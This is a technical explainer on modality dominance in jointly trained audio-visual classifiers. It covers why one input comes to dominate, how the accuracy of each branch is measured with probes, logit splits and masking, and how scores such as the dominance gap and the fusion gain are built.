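# Measuring modality dominance in audio-visual classifiers: unimodal accuracy gaps and audio-visual ratios

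## How a joint audio-visual classifier comes to rely on one input

An audio-visual classifier is a neural network that takes in two kinds of input, or modalities, the sound and the images of a video clip, and assigns the clip to one of a fixed list of classes, such as emotions or kinds of action. Researchers usually train it jointly, which means that one part of the network processes the sound, another part processes the images, and a single training objective adjusts both at once. The resulting classifier often relies mainly on one modality and leaves the other underused or undertrained, even though two inputs carry at least as much information as one and the combined classifier should therefore do at least as well as a classifier with only the sound or only the images. This problem is called modality dominance. The literature also uses the terms modality imbalance, modality competition,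 unimodal bias and greedy learning, which do not all mean quite the same thing.

### Two encoders, one classifier, one loss

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses notation that much of the later work follows. Its classifier has two encoders, or branches, one for each modality. Both are versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network designed for image recognition. The audio encoder receives a spectrogram, which is a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The visual encoder receives only three still frames from a ten-second clip, or a single frame from a clip of two or three seconds.

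Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, its features. Write $\varphi_a$ for the audio features and $\varphi_v$ for the visual ones. In late fusion the two lists go end to end into one long list, and a single linear classifier turns that list into a score for each class:

$$f = W[\varphi_a ; \varphi_v] + b$$

Here $f$ holds one score per class (the scores are also known as logits), $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row per class, and $b$ is a constant offset for each class. Some columns of $W$ only ever multiply audio features and the rest only ever multiply visual features, so the matrix splits into two blocks, $W_a$ and $W_v$:

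$$f = W_a \varphi_a + W_v \varphi_v + b$$

The first term depends only on the sound and the second only on the images. Classifying the joined features is equivalent to adding two separate sets of class scores, and no information passes between the encoders before that sum.

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. For a clip whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows as $p_y$ falls. Training adjusts $W_a$, $W_v$, $b$ and all the weights in the two encoders to lower the average loss.

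### The shared error signal

How much a clip changes each encoder depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy this derivative is simple:

$$e_c = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - 1_{c=y}$$

For the correct class the error is $p - 1$, writing $p$ for the probability of that class. For every other class it is just the probability that the classifier wrongly put there. The chain rule then carries the errors back to the two halves of the network. With $\theta_a$ and $\theta_v$ for the weights inside the encoders,

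$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_a} = e\,\varphi_a^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_a} = \left(\frac{\partial \varphi_a}{\partial \theta_a}\right)^{\top} W_a^{\top} e,$$

and the visual side is the same with $v$ in place of $a$. The audio update contains audio features, audio weights and $e$. The visual update contains visual features, visual weights and the same $e$. As Peng and colleagues point out, $e$ is the only thing that connects the training of one encoder to the training of the other, and it comes from the fused prediction. It takes no account of which modality produced that prediction.

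Suppose that early in training the classifier gives the correct class of some clip a probability $p$ of 0.2, and the visual features are still close to noise. The audio encoder then picks up a useful cue, and its scores alone raise $p$ to 0.9, which takes a rise of about 3.6 in the correct class's score relative to the others. Although the visual encoder has learned nothing, the correct-class error signal that reaches it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in size. The errors on the wrong classes always add up to $1 - p$, so their total also falls to an eighth. A visual classifier training by itself in the same state would still get a correct-class signal of 0.8.

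Each training clip that the audio encoder gets wrong still sends a large error to the visual encoder, so the visual encoder loses most of its training signal only when the audio encoder fits nearly all of the training clips. An audio encoder that has memorised those clips reduces the visual encoder's signal as much as one that has learned a cue that generalises to new clips.

The argument does not depend much on the number or type of modalities. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives it for any number of modalities. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026), a paper on graph data with text and images, gives it for a linear model with two branches, where the text branch shrinks the remaining prediction error, so the gradient for the visual encoder vanishes even if its features are still poor. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos,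 2026) shows a training run on text, sound and video in which the text loss falls fast, the joint loss follows it, and the audio and visual losses hardly move.

Joint training weakens the gradient for the stronger modality's encoder as well as the weaker one's. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, compare the audio gradient in a joint model with the gradient in an audio-only model that has the same audio weights. Adding the images multiplies the exponentiated score of each wrong class $k$ by $e^{v_k - v_y}$, where $v_k$ and $v_y$ are the visual scores of the wrong and the right class. Once the visual scores favour the right class, these factors are below one, so the predicted probability $p$ of the right class rises and the error passed back to both encoders shrinks. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, they found that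 the audio branch was more accurate than the visual branch but less accurate than an audio-only model. Its gradient was also smaller than the audio-only model's, and the difference widened in the middle of training.

The inequality does not hold for every clip at every training step. On a clip where the images favour a wrong class, the corresponding factor is above one, and the audio encoder can get a *larger* gradient than it would if trained alone. The inequality therefore describes a joint model that already fits its training data.

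### How the problem came to light

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that adding inputs to a video classifier can lower its final accuracy. They trained classifiers on Kinetics, a benchmark of about 260,000 videos covering 400 human actions. A model with only the video frames reached 72.6%. Adding sound lowered accuracy to 71.4%, adding optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames) to 71.3%, and adding both to 70.0%.

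These numbers are odd because the joint network contains every single-modality network as a special case. Setting the classifier weights on the audio features to zero leaves the video-only model, with the same accuracy. So a solution at least that good exists, and training did not reach it.

Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training data that do not carry over to new data. The joint audio-and-video model had lower training error than the video-only model but higher validation error. They named two causes. A joint network has more parameters, nearly twice as many in the audio-visual case, so it overfits more easily. Audio also overfits faster than video, so no single training schedule suits both. Stopping training early left the video encoder underfitted. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the joint model beat the video-only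 model by only 0.3 points.

Peng and colleagues then found the same problem even in a joint model that outperformed both single-modality models. On VGGSound, a large dataset of videos that its makers selected for their sounds, the audio-only model scored 44.3%, the visual-only model 31.0% and the joint model 49.1%. But when they froze each encoder of the joint model and trained a new classifier on it, both encoders did worse than those trained alone, and the visual encoder's accuracy fell further. On CREMA-D, the joint model's final accuracy was lower than that of the audio-only model, at 51.7% against 52.5%. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a joint model's encoders are undertrained, so later researchers have also measured each branch separately.

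### Why one modality wins

The shared error signal explains how a modality that is ahead stays ahead, but not which modality gets ahead first, and the theories differ on this.

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes the greedy learner hypothesis, which is that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest and then stops learning to use the other. Wu and colleagues assume that both modalities are informative about the label, though to different degrees. Their networks exchange information between the branches at several layers and have a separate loss for each branch, so the derivation above does not carry over directly. These networks still came to rely on one modality, which suggests that late fusion with a single loss is not the only route to dominance.

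Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modality Competition* that chance plays a large part in which modality a joint network learns. They prove their results for a simplified setting with one-layer encoders, whose features the network adds together, and synthetic data in which each modality has one feature per class. In a small share of clips ($\mu_1$ for one modality and $\mu_2$ for the other), that feature is too weak to determine the class. A network trained on a single modality learns its features well and has a test error of about that modality's $\mu$. Both kinds of network reach zero training error, but the joint network learns only one modality's feature for each class.

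Which modality the classifier comes to rely on depends partly on the random starting weights. Some neuron in each encoder happens to line up slightly with the class's feature, and at each step that alignment grows roughly in proportion to a power of itself (the square or higher), so a small initial difference between the encoders becomes large. With squared growth and starting alignments of 0.011 and 0.010, the larger reaches 1 when the smaller has only reached about 0.1. By then the loss and the error signal are shrinking, so the smaller alignment stays small until training has nearly converged. A modality with a stronger feature is more likely to dominate, but not certain to. Because this process runs separately for each class, the same network can rely on sound for some classes and images for others.

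The joint model's test error is therefore roughly an average of the two single-modality errors, weighted by how often each modality wins. If sound alone fails on 4% of clips and images alone on 10%, and sound wins 70% of the classes, the joint model fails on about 5.8%, which is worse than sound alone. Taken literally, the theorem means that joint training never beats the best single modality, but the VGGSound result above shows that real networks sometimes do. The theorem is therefore better read as describing a pressure on training than as predicting accuracy. Huang and colleagues also describe the losing encoder as close to random guessing, but they prove only that its test error is at least $1/K$ for $K$ classes. An encoder that fails on one class and gets every other one right would meet that bound.

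If the encoders' initial state determines which modality the classifier relies on, changing that state should change the result. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) uses the same data model but first trains each encoder alone, so that neither starts joint training with an advantage due to chance.

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2023) analyzes networks that have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them, which makes exact calculation possible. It shows that a late-fusion network goes through a unimodal phase, during which it has learned one modality but has not started learning the other. The later the fusion, the longer this phase lasts. With enough training data, the network eventually learns the second modality, but with too little it may overfit first, which makes the bias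 permanent.

The modality a network learns first need not be the one that contributes most to the final prediction, a mismatch called superficial modality preference. In a linear model with one audio input and one visual input, trained with squared-error loss from weights near zero, the initial gradient update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the target. Multiplying the audio input by ten makes its covariance ten times larger without adding information. The model can then learn the audio first, even if the images predict the target better.

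### Three claims inside one word

"The classifier is audio-dominated" can mean three things, and a model can satisfy one without the others.

A classifier's reliance on audio can mean that the sound carries more information about the label. This depends on the data as the encoders receive them. For example, one frame from a clip of someone speaking shows much less than the moving face does. VGGSound favours audio because its makers built it around sounds. Even a well-trained classifier would rely more on audio there, so forcing the two branches to be equal would have no benefit in itself.

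A joint classifier's reliance on audio can mean that joint training has left the audio encoder better trained than the visual one. The natural comparison for each encoder is a model of the same design trained on that modality alone. Both encoders can fall short of these unimodal models, as Wei and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each found on CREMA-D. Xu and colleagues saw the larger drop in the video branch.

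Audio dominance can also mean that the final decision depends more on the sound. Wu and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in a hand-gesture classifier that takes colour video and depth maps. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when they cut it off from the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% when cut off from the colour information. The decision therefore rested almost entirely on depth. These results do not show whether the colour encoder had learned poor features or whether colour video had anything to add. A network can also have a good visual encoder but make little use of it if the weights in $W_v$ stay small.

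No single measurement tests all three claims. A unimodal reference estimates how much information a given design can extract from one modality, but it cannot show what happens inside a joint model. The accuracy of one branch of the joint model shows what that encoder has learned. Comparing the audio and visual branches mixes the information claim with the training claim, because the accuracy gap between them may have existed before joint training. Removing or masking an input tests how much the model's decision depends on it.

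The discrepancy ratio, which Peng and colleagues use to compare the confidence of the two branches during training, reflects how well each branch fits the current batch of training clips. Kaffeza and colleagues object that quantities of this kind "confuse how quickly a modality fits training data" with its contribution to correct predictions. Their experiments use sentiment data, but they cite a precedent from audio-visual speech recognition. In the 1990s, designers of recognisers that combined sound with images of the speaker tried to weight the two streams by likelihood, a measure of how well a model of each stream fit the signal. Likelihood proved an unstable guide to which stream was reliable, particularly when the noise level changed, and the field moved to criteria based on recognising the words correctly.

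## Ways to measure the accuracy of one branch

A jointly trained classifier makes one prediction per clip, so the accuracy of its audio branch has to be defined separately. Researchers do this by adding a second model, a new classifier, a rule for dividing the scores, or a substitute for the images. These approaches measure different things, but papers report the results under similar names, such as "audio accuracy" and "unimodal accuracy". For one training method on CREMA-D, two of these measurements gave audio accuracies of 58% and 95%.

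### A separate model for each input

The simplest measure is the test accuracy of a unimodal reference trained separately from the joint model. For sound, a researcher takes the design of the audio encoder, gives it new random weights, adds a linear classifier with one output per class, and trains both on the audio of the training clips with cross-entropy loss. The resulting accuracy shows how well that encoder design can classify from sound, given that number of clips and that training schedule.

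The accuracy of a unimodal model depends on the experimental setup. On CREMA-D, the audio-only model of Peng and colleagues reached 52.5%, while the one in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reached 59.3%. A unimodal model is therefore a useful reference only for a joint model from the same pipeline, with the same clips, encoder design and preprocessing.

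Even a shared schedule may not suit both models. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, studied a network that classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch receives a recording's spectrogram and the other its raw waveform. These are two views of one sound, but the training problem is the same as with sound and images. When the researchers trained the spectrogram branch alone with the joint model's settings, two of ten runs stopped before they had begun to fit the training data. The researchers then gave the branch its own settings, including a lower learning rate and a gradual warm-up. They also trained the joint model with these settings, to check that the settings did not explain the difference between the two models.

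A low branch accuracy is ambiguous without a reference, since the input may be uninformative or the encoder undertrained. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a synthetic version of ImageNet with three artificial modalities, each given a chosen share of the data. In one setting, the three encoders of a late-fusion network had fairly similar accuracies of 6.7%, 6.4% and 2.6%. Separate networks, one per modality, scored 6.5%, 6.1% and 74.4%. The third modality held nearly all the usable data, and the joint network had probably reached zero training loss before any of its encoders learned much.

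### A new classifier on a frozen encoder

Peng and colleagues used the following protocol to find that their VGGSound encoders were undertrained. It starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the joint model. The researcher discards $W$ and $b$, runs labelled clips through the frozen encoder and stores the features, which for a ResNet-18 are 512 numbers per clip. The researcher then trains a new linear layer to predict the class from these features. For the six emotions of CREMA-D, this layer has 512 × 6 weights and 6 offsets, or 3,078 parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in the encoder. The layer's accuracy on test clips is the branch accuracy.

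This new layer is a linear probe. It measures how much class information a linear classifier can extract from the features, so it may miss information that only a nonlinear classifier could extract.

The choice of clips used to train the probe also affects the measured accuracy. An encoder that has memorised its training clips produces neatly separated features for them, so a probe trained on those clips may place its decision boundaries badly for new ones. Khan and colleagues avoided this by using only recordings held out of the encoder's training. They ran five-fold cross-validation on these recordings, training the probe on four parts and testing it on the fifth each time.

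They also probed an untrained copy of the encoder with the same starting weights. An encoder with random weights still preserves much of its input, so a linear probe on its features can beat chance even if training taught the encoder nothing. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random abnormal recording above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. They counted a branch as improved only if its probe's ROC-AUC exceeded the untrained copy's by more than 0.04.

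A probe and a unimodal reference are not directly comparable, because the reference's encoder and classifier are trained together, while the probe is trained on frozen features. *UBD-Bench* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed this mismatch in a study of driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser-ranging sensor. It froze the encoder of the single-sensor model and the matching encoder of the joint model, then trained a new decoder, the part that turns features into an output, on each. Both decoders had the same design, starting weights, data and training budget, so the only remaining difference was how the encoder was trained.

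Giving both encoders a new decoder before comparing them changes the measured gap slightly. MapTRv2, a model that draws road maps from sensor data, scored 59.49 with LiDAR alone (on a 100-point precision scale) and 58.53 after its encoder received a new decoder. The LiDAR encoder from the joint model scored 61.86 in the same test, 3.33 points higher. Comparing it with the original LiDAR-only model would have given a gap of 2.37 points. The camera encoder from joint training did worse than its single-sensor counterpart in every comparison that Liu and colleagues report.

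The result also depends on how much of the branch stays frozen. In MapTR, an earlier mapping model, the jointly trained camera branch was 10.67 points behind when Liu and colleagues froze everything up to the fusion layer. It was 4.11 points behind when they froze only the image-recognition network at the start of the branch and retrained all later layers. Part of the gap therefore came from the joint model's later layers, and retraining them removed that part.

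### What the features contain and what the classifier uses

A probe learns its own weights, which makes it a poor test of whether the joint classifier relies on a branch. Suppose that the visual encoder is good, and that some matrix $U$ would classify clips well from its features, but the joint classifier contains only a tiny multiple of $U$:

$$f = W_a\varphi_a + \epsilon\,U\varphi_v + b$$

A probe on $\varphi_v$ can learn $U$ at any scale, so its accuracy is the same for $\epsilon = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$. But the influence of the images on $f$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$, the probe still does well, even though changing the images cannot change any of $f$'s predictions.

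The relevant quantity is how much the product $W_v\varphi_v$ varies from clip to clip compared with $W_a\varphi_a$. The size of $W_v$ alone is not enough, because if the encoder's features become a thousand times larger and $W_v$ a thousand times smaller, every prediction stays the same.

Ordinary joint training from random weights probably produces the mismatch of a good visual encoder behind near-zero weights only in milder forms, because the gradient that reaches the encoder contains the factor $W_v^\top$. If the visual weights stay tiny throughout, the encoder hardly trains and will also probe badly. The mismatch is more likely when the encoder was pretrained or trained with an additional loss. The opposite can also occur, when an encoder that has memorised its training clips probes badly on test clips but its large scores still shift the joint prediction.

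### Dividing the classifier's own scores

The joint classifier's own weights can supply a branch accuracy without any new training. Late fusion already adds an audio term to a visual term, so only the offset $b$ remains to be divided, and Peng and colleagues give half of it to each:

$$s_a = W_a\varphi_a + \frac{b}{2}, \qquad s_v = W_v\varphi_v + \frac{b}{2}$$

The audio branch's prediction for each clip is the class with the highest entry in $s_a$, and the branch's accuracy is the share of clips it predicts correctly. A softmax over $s_a$ gives the branch's confidence, which Peng and colleagues use in their discrepancy ratio. They describe $s_a$ as an approximation. They explain the half by analogy with the deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of neural network in which an average of two sets of weights is used to estimate a probability, but this does not establish that half is the correct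 share.

No share is correct, because the joint predictions do not determine the split. Take any vector $c$ with one number per class, add it to the audio part and subtract it from the visual part:

$$s_a' = W_a\varphi_a + \frac{b}{2} + c, \qquad s_v' = W_v\varphi_v + \frac{b}{2} - c$$

The sum $s_a' + s_v'$ is still $f$, so the joint model's predictions, probabilities and loss don't change, but the predictions of each branch can. Suppose a clip shows a sad speaker and the only classes are angry and sad, in that order. If the audio part is (1.0, 0.6) and the visual part is (0.2, 0.9), the total is (1.2, 1.5). The joint model and the visual branch correctly predict "sad", while the audio branch predicts "angry". Adding $c = (-0.5, 0.5)$ to the audio part and subtracting it from the visual part gives (0.5, 1.1) and (0.7, 0.4). The total is the same, but now the audio branch is right and the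 visual branch is wrong. The audio branch's confidence in "sad" rises from 40% to 65%, and the visual branch's falls from 67% to 43%.

The same $c$ applies to every clip, so a moderate $c$ changes the branch predictions only where two classes score close together. A large one can do anything. If $c$ gives one class an enormous bonus, the audio branch predicts that class for every clip, and its accuracy falls to that class's share of the test set. (Adding the same number to all classes has no effect, so a classifier with $K$ classes leaves $K-1$ numbers free.)

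Always giving each branch half of $b$ does not remove the problem. Suppose a second network is identical to the first except that its visual encoder adds a fixed vector $d$ to all its features, and its offset is $b - W_v d$ instead of $b$. The two networks give identical scores for every clip, but Peng and colleagues' formula gives them branch scores that differ by $c = -W_v d/2$. A class's general advantage can be in $b$, in the average audio term or in the average visual term. The training loss depends only on the total, so the way training divides the advantage among these terms is arbitrary.

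The split also requires a classifier that simply adds the two parts. If the features pass through a classifier with several layers, as in the heart-sound network, there is no exact audio part to extract. Networks that exchange information between branches have a more basic problem, because after the exchange the "audio" features already contain visual information. *Multimodal Imbalance-Aware Gradient Modulation for Weakly-supervised Audio-Visual Video Parsing* (2023) describes this problem in models that find which events occur when in a video's sound and pictures. Most of these models use cross-attention, which mixes information from one modality into the features of the other. The paper proposes measuring between the encoders and the cross-attention block, where each branch's features still come from one input.

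### Taking the other input away

Another way to measure audio accuracy is to give the unchanged joint model the sound of each test clip and replace the images with an uninformative input. The resulting accuracy is the audio branch's, and the drop from the model's accuracy with both inputs shows how much its decisions depended on the images.

The result depends on the replacement. In a late-fusion network each choice amounts to the same audio term plus a different addition, where $\bar\varphi_v$ is the average visual feature list over the training clips and $\varphi_v(0)$ is the encoder's output for all-zero frames:

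| Replacement for the images | Scores for the audio branch |
|---|---|
| None (the logit split) | $W_a\varphi_a + b/2$ |
| Visual features set to zero | $W_a\varphi_a + b$ |
| Visual features set to their average | $W_a\varphi_a + W_v\bar\varphi_v + b$ |
| All-zero frames | $W_a\varphi_a + W_v\varphi_v(0) + b$ |
| Frames from another clip, $x_j$ | $W_a\varphi_a + W_v\varphi_v(x_j) + b$ |

In the first four rows, the added term is a constant vector, so these protocols differ by the kind of constant $c$ that the logit split leaves undetermined. Masking at least ties the constant to an input the network could receive, though the network may never have received a similar one.

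The classifier trains on pairs of audio and visual features from the same clip, so it doesn't learn how to handle an all-zero picture. The visual encoder may turn such a picture into features far from those of any real clip, and $W_v$ may turn those features into scores that arbitrarily favour one class. Setting the features themselves to zero is no safer. ResNet-18 features are averages of values that cannot be negative, so a real clip's features are positive, and the classifier almost never receives a list of 512 zeros in training. A drop in accuracy after masking can therefore reflect the loss of useful images or the effect of an unfamiliar input.

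The training method can also affect accuracy when an input is zeroed. Modality dropout, which Khan and colleagues include among their comparisons, sets one randomly chosen input to zero for half of the training samples. If a researcher zeroes an input to compare a network trained this way with an ordinary joint model, part of the network's advantage will come from having trained on zeroed inputs.

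Replacing a branch's signal with its average is milder than removing it. Wu and colleagues use averages because their branches exchange information, and removing the exchange would leave the network without a required input. At each exchange point, the network condenses each branch's activations into a short summary vector and uses both vectors to compute how strongly to amplify each channel. To isolate one branch, Wu and colleagues replace the other branch's summary with its training-set average at every exchange point, so the isolated branch's output depends only on its own modality. They measure each branch's accuracy with and without this replacement, and compute their conditional utilisation rates from the four results. An average can still be unrealistic, since the mean of the features for laughing and crying faces may not match any face.

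Shuffling pairs a clip's sound with images from another real clip, so the features stay realistic. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the video or the audio across samples in models that answer questions about music videos. This keeps the overall distribution of each stream and breaks only the match between them. However, images from a different class are evidence for a wrong answer, which is a drawback when measuring the audio branch alone. With six equally common classes, about five in six shuffled clips get such images, and these can change a prediction that would be right from the sound alone. Shuffled accuracy is therefore likely to understate what the sound can do alone. To approximate the absence of one stream, the paper instead uses random noise with the mean and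 spread of each feature matched to real data, which keeps the scale familiar but removes the content.

Every replacement has some flaw, so it makes sense to try several. Khan and colleagues tried zeros, average features and shuffled features, and the spectrogram branch of their heart-sound network stayed near chance under all three (ROC-AUC between 0.45 and 0.54). An untrained network scored 0.46.

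A small drop also does not prove that a branch is useless, because removing either input may barely change the score if sound and images carry the same information. Khan and colleagues therefore combine three of the measurements, and say that a branch has collapsed only if it meets three conditions. Zeroing its input must change the joint score by less than 0.01, and by less than the variation between training runs. A probe on its features must do no better than the untrained copy, within the 0.04 allowance. The same design, trained alone, must reach a set level, which was 0.80 for the main dataset.

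The spectrogram branch met all three conditions. Zeroing its input changed the score on test recordings by 0.00005. With the waveform set to zero, the branch scored 0.487 inside the joint model, while the same design trained alone scored 0.930. The joint model scored 0.941, the same as the waveform branch trained alone, so its overall score did not show that the larger of its two branches contributed nothing. If the probe had found useful features, the problem would have been the classifier that failed to use them. On another dataset, the first two measurements suggested collapse, but training the branch alone ruled it out.

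### Extra heads that train with the model

Many balancing methods attach a small classifier, or head, to each encoder and train it alongside the joint classifier. The total loss is the joint loss plus a weighted sum of the heads' own losses:

$$L = L_{\text{joint}} + \gamma\,\bigl(L_a + L_v\bigr)$$

At test time the audio head receives audio features and gives an audio prediction, so branch accuracies can be measured without further training. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) uses no separate heads and applies the additional losses to the two halves of the logit split. Each half then has to classify clips on its own, so the loss depends on the constant $c$. This makes the split much less arbitrary than in a model trained only on the joint loss.

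Adding $L_v$ to the training loss changes the visual encoder being measured, because the gradient of $L_v$ flows into the encoder and does not fade when the sound is already enough to classify the clip. On CREMA-D, Fernando and colleagues found that a dedicated head on the visual encoder of their plain joint model scored 22.7%, where chance is 16.7% and a visual-only reference reached 61.0%. When they trained the model on the sum of the joint loss and the heads' losses, the visual head scored 59.7%. The audio head's score hardly changed, rising from 58.0% to 58.8%.

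Fernando and colleagues do not say whether the heads on the plain joint model could influence its encoders. The 22.7% suggests they could not, given what happened when the heads' losses did reach the encoders. Readers of a results table need to know this about every row, because "visual accuracy" can describe either an encoder that learned only from the joint loss or one that had its own visual training.

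### Probes that leave the encoders alone

A probe can also run during training without affecting it if a stop-gradient separates the probe from the encoder. This operation passes the features forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back, so the probe learns from the features without changing the encoder. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) uses such probes only for measurement, in models that learn to match images with text.

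Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, use them to steer training. Their argument starts from the shared error signal. Quantities that come from the joint loss, including Peng and colleagues' discrepancy ratio, reflect the influence of whichever modality already dominates, and so make a poor guide to how well the other one is learning. A probe's loss depends on one encoder's features and on nothing that the joint classifier does with them. Each encoder gets one linear probe with an optimiser of its own, and at every twentieth training step the procedure is as follows:

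1. Split the current batch of 64 shuffled training clips into two halves of 32.
2. Train each probe on its encoder's features for the first half.
3. Score each probe on the second half. Call the accuracy $P_m$, where $m$ is the modality.
4. Update a running average, $\bar P_m \leftarrow 0.1\,P_m + 0.9\,\bar P_m$, which starts at zero.
5. Compute the utilisation gap, $\delta = \max_m \bar P_m - \min_m \bar P_m$.

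Splitting the batch keeps the probe from being scored on clips it has just fitted. The running average reduces noise, which is considerable because one clip out of 32 changes the accuracy by 3.1 points. If successive readings were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation by a factor of about 4.4. Late in a training run on CREMA-D, single readings of the visual probe had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and the running average had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, compared with the 2.1 expected for independent readings. Part of the movement was real, because the visual encoder was still changing.

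The averaging also makes the signal slow to start. At the first reading, the audio probe got 3 of 32 clips right and the visual probe got 5, both consistent with guessing. The running averages were 0.9% for audio and 1.6% for visual. Audio led at all of the remaining 499 readings.

The method then multiplies the weaker encoder's gradient by a factor above one. Each modality's weakness score is its distance from the best modality, divided by the gap between the best and worst modalities plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two modalities, the weaker one's distance from the best equals that gap, so its score is almost exactly 1 whether it trails by 27 points or by 2, and the boost tends to the same size in both cases. Vo and colleagues prove that the boost fades as the gap closes, but with two modalities this happens only once the gap is about as small as the constant.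 In practice, the probes determine which encoder is boosted but have little effect on the size of the boost.

### Two readings of the gap on CREMA-D

Vo and colleagues give two figures for how far the visual branch trails the audio branch in an ordinary joint model on CREMA-D. The utilisation gap during training is 26.8 points. Probes on saved checkpoints give 58.7% for audio and 46.1% for images, a gap of 12.5 points. Both come from the same design, with three frames per clip and five random seeds, and both use linear probes on features that pass back no gradient. They differ in almost everything else:

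| | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | still training, read at the last epoch | frozen, from a saved checkpoint |
| Clips scored | training clips, 32 at a time | apparently test clips |
| Probe's training | 32 clips at every twentieth step | 50 epochs on fixed features |
| Averaging | running average, then mean gap over seeds | difference between the seeds' mean accuracies |
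| Gap | 26.8 points | 12.5 points |

Vo and colleagues do not say explicitly which clips they used to score the later probes, but the accuracies suggest they were almost certainly held-out clips. In one recorded run of their combined method, which boosts the weaker encoder and damps the stronger one, the probes running during training ended at 94.6% for audio and 63.8% for images. Probes on saved checkpoints from the same method reached 57.9% and 55.5%, averaged over seeds. An audio accuracy of 95% on CREMA-D is far above the joint model's accuracy on test clips, so it must have been measured on clips the encoder was trained on.

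The second half of each batch is new to the probe in that step, but the encoder has trained on those clips in every earlier epoch. Splitting the batch guards against overfitting by the tiny probe, but not by the encoder. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that balancing should respond to how well each encoder fits the training data. They put the offset between training and test accuracy at several points, though the numbers above imply closer to 37 points for audio. For images the difference is about 8. The audio encoder overfits far more, which inflates its lead on training clips. This is the most likely reason the gap during training is about twice the gap afterwards.

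The choice of epoch probably does not explain the difference between the two protocols. Vo and colleagues describe the saved checkpoint as the best one in one appendix and as the final one in the next, so it may come from before the end of training. But the gap was larger earlier in training than at the end, at 47.3 points at epoch 25, 45.5 at epoch 50 and 31.3 at epoch 75. If the saved checkpoints come from an earlier epoch, the two protocols differ even more than the table suggests.

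The two measurements can move in opposite directions. By the later probes, the combined method cut the gap from 12.5 points to 2.31. By the probes during training, the recorded run of that method ended with a gap of 30.8 points, compared with 24.5 for ordinary joint training with the same random seed. This is one run, but it is enough to show that the 26.8-point gap can't be compared with the 2.31-point gap as if the method had nearly closed a gap of 27 points.

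The 2.31-point gap is also a difference between averages. The visual probe's accuracy varied by 4.4 points across the five seeds, so it may well have been the more accurate probe in some runs. Positive and negative differences would then partly cancel, so the average size of the gap within a run, ignoring its sign, is at least 2.31 points and probably larger.

Vo and colleagues warn that gaps measured during training are not directly comparable with gaps measured by probes on saved checkpoints, and their results on other datasets support this. They sort datasets into high and low imbalance by whether the gap during training exceeds 15 points. By that measure, CREMA-D is the most imbalanced of all their datasets, ahead of CMU-MOSI (22.2 points) and CH-SIMS (17.8), two sentiment datasets that combine text, sound and video. With probes on saved checkpoints, the gap is 22.1 points for CMU-MOSI,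 13.7 for CH-SIMS and 12.5 for CREMA-D, which makes CREMA-D the least imbalanced of the three.

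## Accuracy gaps and the contribution scores built from them

Each way of measuring a branch gives an accuracy, and researchers combine several accuracies into a single score for how strongly one modality dominates a classifier. Nearly all of these scores use the same five accuracies: $A_{av}$ for the joint model, $A_a$ and $A_v$ for its audio and visual branches, and $R_a$ and $R_v$ for the matching unimodal references.

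The running example is an invented classifier that sorts clips into six equally common classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/6, or about 0.167. The audio branch has an accuracy of 0.55, the visual branch 0.30 and the joint model 0.62.

### The gap, the shortfall and the fusion gain

The dominance gap is the difference between the two branches of one joint model:

$$G = A_a - A_v$$

In the example, the gap is 0.25. Its sign shows which branch classifies better by itself, and its size shows by how much. The gap describes the two encoders after training and does not explain why they differ.

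The shortfall compares each branch with its own reference:

$$S_a = R_a - A_a, \qquad S_v = R_v - A_v$$

It estimates how much accuracy an encoder lost by training jointly instead of alone.

The fusion gain compares the joint model with the best model that uses one input:

$$F = A_{av} - \max(R_a, R_v)$$

It shows whether the second input was worth adding.

Suppose the audio-only reference in the example scores 0.58. If the visual-only reference scores 0.56, the visual shortfall is 0.26, so the visual encoder failed to learn much of what the images contain. If the visual-only reference scores 0.33, the shortfall is 0.03, and the encoder has already learned nearly everything a model of this design can get from the images. The dominance gap is 0.25 and the fusion gain is 0.04 in both cases, so only the visual shortfall shows whether the encoder is undertrained or the images are uninformative.

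Substituting $A_a = R_a - S_a$ and $A_v = R_v - S_v$ into the gap splits it into two parts:

$$G = (R_a - R_v) + (S_v - S_a)$$

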